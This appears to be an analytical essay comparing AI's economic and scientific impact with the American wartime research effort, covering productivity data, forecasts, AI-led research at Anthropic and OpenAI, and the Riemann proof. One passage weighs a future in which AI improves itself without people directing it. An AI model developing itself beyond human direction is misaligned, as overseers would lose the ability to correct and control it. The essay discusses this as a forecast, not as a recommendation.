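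Field considers the objection that 1948 is too early to judge the war's effect on productivity. He notes that manufacturing productivity grew by 1.49 percent a year from 1949 to 1973, less than half the rate of the 1930s. This is evidence against a large, lasting benefit to factories, though growth might have been even slower without the war.

For research, the best evidence is the patent study by Gross and Sampat. They collected the records of 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 contractors, along with the 7,910 inventions that came out of them, and matched these to American patents granted between 1920 and 1979. They then divided the country into "clusters", each consisting of one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they worked out what share of the patents filed from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD-funded work. Their main equation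 can be written as:

log(patents) = effect in that year × log(OSRD share) + cluster's usual level + national level that year + error

The second term accounts for lasting differences in patenting between places, and the third for national booms and slumps. The remaining variation shows whether patenting grew more in the heavily funded clusters than elsewhere.

In the 1930s, patenting followed the same trend in clusters that later got a lot of OSRD money and in those that got little. This matters because OSRD chose strong laboratories, and the comparison would be misleading if their clusters had already been growing faster. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters rose sharply during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew faster for decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding, or 60 percent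 more in one version of the calculation.

Cold War military spending does not appear to explain the result, which hardly changed when Gross and Sampat allowed for how much of each cluster's later research the government had funded. It also held when they counted patents per person or gave more weight to patents that others cited. The effect came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and mainly from electrical and electronic technology. So OSRD made existing centres of invention much stronger and created few new ones.

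The study compares clusters with each other, so it can't show whether the war increased the total amount of American invention. Suppose two clusters each produce 100 patents a year before the war. If the funded cluster later rises to 150 while the other stays at 100, it is 50 percent ahead. It is also 50 percent ahead if it rises to 120 while the other falls to 80, but in that case inventors have only moved and the total is unchanged. Gross and Sampat found that patenting did decline in the less funded clusters, so some of the gain was probably movement.

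The findings on jobs have the same problem. In 1980, electrical industries in counties that had done related OSRD research employed roughly 90 percent more people than those industries did elsewhere. But some of those jobs may have come from other counties, and there are no comparable employment figures from before the war.

Comparing the United States with Britain and France avoids some of these problems, and supports the finding that American invention shifted towards electronics. But the larger share of patents in electronics could have come with fewer patents in other fields. In one comparison, American inventors may have lost a little ground in the fields with the least OSRD funding. Patents are also only an indirect measure of productivity.

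It would therefore be easy for AI to exceed the war's measured effect on manufacturing by 1948, but much harder to exceed the effect that electronics had by 2000, however much of that effect one credits to the war.

### American productivity since 2019

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of 2.1 percent over the whole year. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Workers now produce nearly 5 percent more per hour than they would have if the earlier rate had continued.

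The timing weakens the case for crediting AI with this. Almost three of those seven years passed before ChatGPT came out, and the period includes a pandemic that closed many low-productivity businesses and changed where people worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes, but they expect large and persistent effects eventually.

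The economist Alex Imas used to agree that the gains from AI hadn't reached the national figures. He changed his mind in March, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), after a large upward revision to productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had left output unchanged but lowered its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which meant businesses had produced the same amount with less labour than statisticians had thought. AI would have this effect, but so would almost any other improvement in efficiency.

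Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). That would be roughly a tenth of the extra growth. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD says that productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, and that his calculation for 2026 was negative. He spoke in July, before the stronger figures for the summer, so the 2026 calculation may look better now.

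Mihov's point matters because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. Frey (2026) reports in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which adjusts for how intensively people and machines are used, grew by only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025. Frey calls this labour productivity, but he links to the bank's page on total factor productivity, which would explain why the figure is so much lower than the headline one.

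Better national statistics would make AI's effect on productivity easier to measure. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) had to estimate this effect indirectly from industry data because the American accounts have no line for AI. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the result was less reliable when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread in each industry.

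### Growth from building data centres

AI has had a more obvious effect on GDP through construction and equipment. The contribution of any kind of spending to growth is roughly:

contribution = (increase in spending − increase in related imports) ÷ GDP

The four largest spenders spent about $250 billion in 2024 and plan to spend $730 billion in 2026, an average increase of $240 billion a year. If everything they bought were made and installed in America, this would add roughly three quarters of a percentage point to annual GDP growth before inflation. But GDP subtracts imports, so a server imported from Taiwan adds nothing when a company buys it. If servers and networking equipment make up 65 percent of the spending, as at Google, and all of it is imported, the contribution falls to about a quarter of a point. The true figure is probably between the two, but could be lower because the companies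 also build abroad.

Rising prices also take away some of it. The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that demand for memory and logic chips had outrun supply and pushed up the cost of other goods that use them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Vice Chair Says AI's Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

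This contribution also depends on spending continuing to rise. If the four companies spent $730 billion again in 2027, that spending would add nothing to the year's growth. Weapons orders during the war likewise raised GDP quickly while they were growing, even though, by Field's figures, manufacturers were becoming less efficient at the time.

### More code than software

Experiments on single tasks show much better results for AI. In a study of 5,172 customer-service workers, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent, with the largest gains among beginners, according to HuffPost Greece's *Μήπως χρησιμοποιούμε την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη όπως χρησιμοποιήσαμε αρχικά τον ηλεκτρισμό;*. But Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in June that such gains don't automatically become measurable productivity for a firm, and that quality can suffer when people rely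 on AI for tasks it does badly.

Programming is the clearest case. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how the first two figures can fit together. Coding activity that rises by 180 percent is 2.8 times what it was. If writing code makes up a share *s* of the work needed for a release, and everything else takes as long as before, then:

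new releases ÷ old releases = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 36 percent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks, so even if code were instant and free, releases would rise by only a little over half. This assumes the extra code was as useful as the old code, which it may not have been. As for the downloads, people need only so many new apps, and some of the new ones may not be very good.

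In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay (the number of programmers multiplied by their wages) should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. But this follows only if customers want a lot more software when it gets cheaper. If they don't, higher productivity means companies need fewer programmers, and total pay could fall.

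There is little evidence on how AI affects profits. Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika*, a Turkish column that relays other people's surveys, reports that 89 percent of organisations use AI somewhere, but only 6 percent say that it contributes at least 5 percent of their operating profit. About three quarters of the organisations with strong results had redesigned their work around AI, compared with about a quarter of the rest. The redesign may have caused the strong results, or well-run companies may be better at both. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that executives are talking about AI more on calls with investors, but they have good reason to tell shareholders that their expensive AI purchases are working.

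Furman divides companies into three groups, which national productivity figures combine. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI and have gained little so far. Most haven't used it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and gained a lot.

### Low and high forecasts

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. He warns that savings on individual tasks can't simply be carried over to the whole economy, as Delo's *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva* explains. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a standard result in economics:

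productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value. He then assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the saving, he averaged two experiments, one in customer service and one in writing, and got a 27 percent cut in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4 percent:

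4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is the gain in total factor productivity over a whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 23 percent is now the weakest number in the calculation. It came from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a separate system for each job. A general model needs much less preparation, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply. The 20 percent also looks low, since it dates from before AI agents could carry out long tasks. The table keeps Acemoglu's formula and changes the inputs. The figures in the second and third columns are illustrations, not estimates.

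| | Acemoglu, 2024 | Cheaper AI | Cheaper and more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of these worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost saving on each task | 14.4% | 14.4% | 20% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.4 |

A generous update makes the forecast six times higher, but still modest. To raise total factor productivity by one percentage point a year for a decade, AI would have to cut costs by about 21 percent across half of all work in the economy. Adoption figures show that current models are nowhere near that in actual use.

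Acemoglu's formula works best for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster research, where optimists expect the biggest gains. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said in November that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average, but he gave no number. His speech was less of a forecast than the headlines suggested. He also described a future in which AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and unemployment rises, according to Mint's *Could AI boom trigger a jobs crisis?*

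Furman expects growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5 percent a year to around 2.5 percent, and dismisses the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra point a year would leave output per hour about 10 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. Frey thinks Americans would be lucky to match the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year before the boom faded. Even Furman, an optimist, forecasts slower growth than during that boom, though it could last longer.

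Generative AI's boost to growth might be temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues see encouraging signs that the technology will raise the level of productivity, but they note that its effect on growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level.

### Waiting for the gains

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use what they call the productivity J-curve to explain why the gains might come late. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, a company has to train people and reorganise its work. This takes time and labour, but most of the results, such as better procedures and new skills, never appear in the statistics as output.

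Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and the company moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output drops to $9.5 million and productivity appears to fall by 5 percent, even though the five employees are building something valuable. If the redesign works, the same 100 people might later produce $11 million. Productivity then appears to rise by about 16 percent from its low point, which overstates the improvement because the low figure left out the work on the redesign. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

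The argument is plausible, and the electric motor fits it well. If it is right, Furman's first group of companies would be in the dip now. But one would expect weak productivity both during a J-curve and if AI had little effect. Delo likewise argues that a slow start proves neither that the technology has failed nor that a leap is coming.

Many people who make the argument don't say how long they would wait for the gains. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects them to appear once companies stop cutting costs and start building, but gives no date. Mint's *AI's productivity promise* says the delay should be much shorter than it was for computers, but doesn't say how short. Without a date, supporters could blame the delay for bad figures in 2027 and still do so in 2035.

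The argument that the benefits of wartime mobilisation would reach factories later was easier to test because enough time had passed. Nobody could have ruled it out in 1948, but Field could look at the next 25 years, when manufacturing productivity grew more slowly than it had before the war.

Earlier technologies offer rough dates for when AI might raise productivity. Electricity took about forty years from Edison's first power station to the large productivity gains of the 1920s, and the same delay after ChatGPT's release would put AI's gains in the early 2060s. Personal computers took about fifteen years from IBM's first model to the boom of the late 1990s, which would put AI's gains around 2037. If AI spreads faster than computers did, total factor productivity should clearly rise before then. The companies buying AI chips have less time to earn a return, because most of the equipment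 they bought in 2026 will need replacing by around 2032.

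## The argument that AI is larger because it can automate research

Many people who expect AI to surpass the wartime research effort think that it will speed up invention itself, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technological progress depends on how much research effort goes into it.
2. AI will be able to do research as well as skilled scientists.
3. The supply of AI researchers can grow far faster than any human workforce.
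4. Nothing else that research needs, such as equipment or time for experiments, will hold it back much.
5. So AI could deliver decades of progress within a few years.

If the first four claims are true, the advances that follow will be much larger than radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. The argument is a forecast, so the modest productivity figures of 2026 don't refute it.

### Moving scientists and copying them

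Training a physicist takes years, so OSRD recruited physicists from universities and companies. The Radiation Laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to a staff of more than 4,000, largely by taking people away from other work. By October 1941 OSRD's projects had involved most of the country's leading physicists, so few were left to recruit. Radar research therefore grew enormously, but the country's total research effort must have grown much less.

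A company with a trained model can run another copy as soon as it has the chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how fast the supply of AI researchers could grow. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives the yearly growth in the number of equally able models that companies could run:

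10 × 2.5 = 25

The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. Twenty-five-fold growth is an increase of 2,400 percent, hence the estimate that AI effort is growing 600 times faster.

This growth matters only once AI contributes as much to research as people do, because more copies of a model that can't do the work don't help. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it well within one. In their conservative case for the ten years after that, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, but research effort still rises fivefold a year. By the end of the ten years, it is about ten million times as large.

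### A century of progress in ten years

To work out what so much effort would produce, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times the effort produces about 32 times the progress. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 2.4, the world needs about nine times as many researchers to keep progressing at the same rate each time technology doubles.

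Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. They estimated that research effort has risen about 20-fold since 1930, while technology has kept improving at roughly the same rate.

In this formula, 4 percent more researchers each year produce technological growth of 1.25 percent a year. Fitting a century of that into ten years means growing at 12.5 percent. Making progress ten times faster at the outset takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times, as much effort. Ideas then keep getting harder. Over an ordinary century, research effort would grow about 50-fold to make up for this, and it now has to do so within a decade:

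21.5 × 50 ≈ 1,080

MacAskill and Moorhouse get about 620 in their derivation because they count ten years of 4 percent growth as 40 percent, when it compounds to 48 percent. Elsewhere they say roughly 1,000, which is closer to what their formula gives. The difference hardly matters in their conservative case, where effort grows ten-million-fold. They calculate that this growth would bring more than 300 years of progress.

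A bigger problem is that Bloom's estimates describe a 20-fold increase in research effort, and nobody knows whether the same exponents hold for a ten-million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an alternative, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount to the rate instead of multiplying it. The reasoning is that a growing number of researchers would first do the tasks they could divide among themselves, until the remaining work was mostly waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next.

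If research effort rises fivefold a year, it reaches about ten million times its present level after a decade. In this version, growth by then is 19.6 percent a year, about 13 times the usual rate of 1.5 percent. Growth over the whole decade averages about 10.6 percent a year, which makes roughly 70 years of progress in ten. However, this version leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. Including that effect at its past strength cuts the result to about 35 years of progress.

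| Formula | Research effort after ten years | Progress in those ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 1,000 times today's | 100 years |
| Standard, conservative AI case | 10 million times | more than 300 years |
| Logarithmic, ideas no harder to find | 10 million times | about 70 years |
| Logarithmic, ideas get harder | 10 million times | about 35 years |

Even the last row would mean 35 years of progress in ten across the whole economy, which would be extraordinary. MIT boasted of 25 years of progress in five, but only in radar. So the argument can hold even if returns to effort are much lower, provided that AI can do the research and nothing else holds back progress.

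### What AI researchers did in 2026

In August 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of the AI research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction, though a person still supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

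Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how Anthropic divides its work between people and AI, not how fast the work goes. Anthropic has also looked for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress and hasn't found one.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before:

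1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Research would go about a third faster. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half the total time the work takes. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the company's code.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic is measuring itself. It examined its own Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. It sells Claude, so it benefits from a high figure, though it has also used such figures to argue for slowing AI development. The rise since February is probably better evidence than the level, because a biased method would have inflated the February figure too. Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D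 work* that other developers could produce the same index and let outsiders check it.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September, saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and direct the work. They also had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

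So far AI seems much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing. OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than the agents at judging which ideas to pursue, and METR found that none of the tests models designed for it were useful.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives another example of the same strength. In 2024, AI systems given the code and data behind a published paper could reproduce its results about 20 percent of the time. Fifteen months later, they had more or less mastered the test. Reproducing results is useful work that many scientists neglect, but someone else has already found the answer.

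### The Riemann proof

AI has solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Zvi's newsletter reported in November that Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and the claim now has much stronger support. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct on 21 November.

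Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which only tests whether each step follows by strict logic and doesn't work like an AI model. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The communities ran the proof through several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

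Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard version of the Riemann hypothesis, a check that was needed because a flawless proof could still prove the wrong statement (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the check on his own computer (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). Another team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026).

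It is therefore reasonable to treat the Riemann Hypothesis as proved. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a broader version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay, and its rules require at least two years of scrutiny after publication. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof.

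The result surprised even Anthropic. The company recounts that someone there had earlier asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and that Claude failed but proved a lesser result along the way. In August, three months before Alpöge had a full proof, Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

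On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries another of the institute's prizes. A month later it announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September.

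A year earlier, such announcements deserved much less trust. In November 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found little-noticed solutions already online. Ten days later Harmonic announced that its model had proved another. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the proof was valid but was for the easier of two versions of the problem. Mathematicians caught both exaggerations quickly because anyone can inspect a proof, which isn't true of a company's internal productivity figures.

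### Who did the thinking

How far these results support the second premise depends partly on what people contributed. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described the progress he had made with Alpöge. Their approach built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

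Buckmaster says that OpenAI reached its answer by the same route. Some people accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which it strongly denies. If Buckmaster is right, people devised the strategy that OpenAI's agents carried out, reportedly with 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. That would still be impressive, but the agents would have worked more like a very large team of assistants than an independent scientist.

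The Riemann proof is better evidence of independence. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, but that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of the subject. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, combined in a new way, but at first glance he thought the Riemann proof was different.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He may well be right, but mathematics suits AI unusually well, for reasons that Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

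In one thought experiment, six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, together produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of over $1 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, it makes sense to run them even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of success. The calculation works only if checking an answer is cheap. The proof checker Lean makes it cheap in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for a new drug or a theory of inflation.

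Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so success there can't show whether the need for experiments will slow research in other fields. The Riemann proof will confirm many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis, but it has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

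### Limited by plant

The wartime effort met many obstacles that more thinking could not have removed quickly. After the Chicago physicists achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, they knew in principle how to make plutonium, but their reactor was far too weak to make enough for a bomb. DuPont had to build enormous reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The first started up in September 1944, and its plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945.

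The first Hanford reactor also shut itself down soon after it started. The reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs the neutrons needed to sustain it. Physicists identified the cause within days, but they discovered the problem only by running a full-sized reactor. DuPont's engineers had left room for extra fuel, and adding it overcame the effect.

Penicillin is a more mixed case. In 1942 there were too few factories to make it. Researchers partly made up for the shortage by finding better strains of the mould and better nutrients for it, so that each tank yielded far more.

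MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to do the same on a much larger scale. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing each one and analysing its results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

Generous and colleagues give three examples of AI already doing this. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best structure predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that pace, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, an AI model, until the 2070s. Another model forecasts weather up to 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have brought until about 2045. AI has also predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken about 160 years at the previous rate of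 2,500 a year.

These results are impressive, but they are all predictions based on past measurements. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. Someone still has to make a predicted material and test whether it is useful.

### How much thought can replace

MacAskill and Moorhouse also build equipment into their formula. They split research effort into thought and physical inputs:

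research effort = thought^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

The 0.7 comes from labour's share of American research spending. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the 1,080-fold increase in effort requires about 22,000 times as much thought. The paper allows for 10,000 times as much, but even 22,000 is far below the ten million in its conservative case.

This formula has no ceiling because it assumes that enough thought can make up for any shortage of equipment. That assumption fails for plutonium, which nobody can make without a reactor. Suppose instead that experiments nobody can shorten take up 30 percent of the time in a typical project. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3), and a decade would bring 33 years of progress at the old pace.

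So the same 30 percent can be a minor nuisance or a hard limit, depending on how far thought can replace experiments. This probably varies a great deal between fields. Chip designers already test most of their ideas in simulation, whereas doctors have to wait five years to learn whether a drug is safe after that long.

Some delays come from institutions rather than nature. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. A government could cut that kind of delay, as OSRD's medical committee showed with penicillin, but it could not make a patient's body react any sooner.

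MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could together supply a century's worth. This is their weakest reply, because a thousand years of progress in number theory would not by itself build a house or cure a disease. They concede part of the difficulty in a footnote. When a sector becomes much more productive, its share of the economy often shrinks. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1 percent of GDP, so even a huge advance in farming would add little to the total.

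Physical inputs might also grow quickly if robots could build factories and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that works enough hours to replace five employees who are each paid $50,000 a year. After $25,000 of running costs, it would earn $225,000 a year and pay for itself in less than six months. No such robot exists, and they describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". People would still have to do most of the physical work in the first years after AI matched human researchers.

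### Whether the loop sustains itself

Unlike most research, AI research makes a product that can help with the next round. Better models could find better training methods, which would produce still better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers three futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress could stall, perhaps for lack of energy and chips. It could continue with people directing it, or AI could eventually improve itself without them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but progress in most technologies looks exponential until shortly before it slows down.

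A feedback loop of this kind doesn't have to accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of the 1959 Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier. It saved some time for researchers, including those at Xerox designing the next photocopier, but that feedback loop died out almost at once.

What matters is how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose that one doubling of AI's research ability leads to *r* further doublings, each of which leads to *r* more. If *r* is below 1, the total is finite:

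1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If *r* is 0.6, the loop stops after 2.5 doublings, a gain of less than sixfold. If *r* is above 1, each round produces a bigger gain than the last, and progress accelerates until it hits some physical limit.

Past gains in software suggest that doubling research effort has usually more than doubled performance, which would put *r* above 1. But researchers also had faster computers each year to test their ideas on, which may explain some of those gains. An AI that improved only its own software would not have that help. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

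Their conservative case doesn't depend on the loop, but it requires AI to first match the whole human research workforce, including the people who choose the questions. In 2026, mathematics was the only field where AI had come close to that.

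## What evidence would settle the comparison

The public has had ChatGPT for only four years, and nobody could have judged the wartime research effort properly four years after it ended. Historians credit the war with microwave electronics and part of modern computing because they have seen how both developed, and nobody knows yet how AI will develop.

### The war as seen from 1945 and 1950

If one counts from when each effort's results reached the public, AI is now about where the wartime inventions were in 1949. Counting from the first heavy spending instead puts AI at roughly 1944, since the NDRC began work in mid-1940 and the AI companies' spending took off in 2023. By 1944, radar and the proximity fuze worked, but the most expensive project had not yet produced a weapon.

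At the end of 1945, a well-informed American knew about the bomb, radar and the proximity fuze from official announcements, and could get penicillin from a pharmacy. They would probably have ranked the bomb first and expected cheap atomic power to follow. They would hardly have considered computing, because the Army didn't show ENIAC to the press until February 1946 and the British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s.

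By 1950 the Soviet Union had the bomb too. Bell Laboratories had announced the transistor, but no ordinary product used one. Statistics would have been even more misleading. Patenting in the places and fields that OSRD had funded most had fallen from its wartime peak, so anyone who ran Gross and Sampat's analysis in 1950 would have concluded that the effect was temporary, but it was still growing in 1970. An observer also couldn't have looked up total factor productivity, which economists began to use widely only after Robert Solow's 1957 paper.

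People at first overrated nuclear power and underrated computing. The fact that AI is new is therefore a reason to be uncertain about its importance, but not to think that people underrate it.

Four years in, AI has far more users than electronic computers had at the same age. Penicillin is closer to AI in how widely it was used, since doctors prescribed it routinely by 1949. Neither AI nor the wartime inventions had clearly raised national productivity after four years. By then the atomic bomb had changed relations between states more than AI has.

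### Tests and thresholds

The table gives one test for each meaning of a technological jump. An asterisk marks a threshold that is largely a matter of choice.

| Measure | Wartime value | AI, late 2026 | Comparable | Larger | Data | Earliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: years ahead of the earlier trend | Radar, 20 (MIT's claim); bomb, about 7,000 | About 3 | 10* | Over 20* | Epoch Capabilities Index | 2031 for comparable, 2039 for larger |
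| Productivity: rise in annual total factor productivity growth, kept up for ten years | Disputed; at most about 1 point | No clear rise | 0.65 points* | Over 1 point | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2037 |
| Direction of research: extra growth in patenting in the most affected fields | Over 50% by 1970 | Too early to measure | 25–50%* | Over 50% | Patent offices | 2037 for a first reading, 2047 for a full one |
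| Power: one country's lead over its rivals | Four-year atomic monopoly | About nine months | Four years | A lead that makes a major rival give way* | Independent tests, government estimates | About 2030 |

The capability thresholds use radar as the comparison because almost no technology could match the bomb. AI Impacts begins to count a discontinuity as moderate at ten years, which is the lower threshold. The upper threshold of twenty years is the lead that MIT's claim implies for radar, and it may be too high.

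The dates follow from the slopes of Epoch's two trend lines. Reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the older line gained 6, so each year adds to AI's lead:

(14 − 6) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.3 years

The lead was about three years in June 2026. If both slopes hold, it will reach ten years in late 2031 and twenty in 2039. This lead, like the one in the radar claim, builds up gradually rather than in a single sudden break. The projection also assumes that Epoch can keep finding tests hard enough to measure new models.

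For productivity, the "larger" threshold is about one percentage point a year, which deliberately favors the war. Total factor productivity grew by about 2 percent a year in the post-war period and has recently grown by about 1 percent, and the threshold credits the war with the whole difference. Field would credit it with much less, and by his figures for manufacturing almost any gain from AI would be larger. The lower threshold comes from the computer boom of the late 1990s, which added about 0.65 points a year, according to an estimate that *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses as a benchmark. Of the technologies that grew out of wartime research, computing has had the clearest effect on productivity, though much of the credit belongs to later work.

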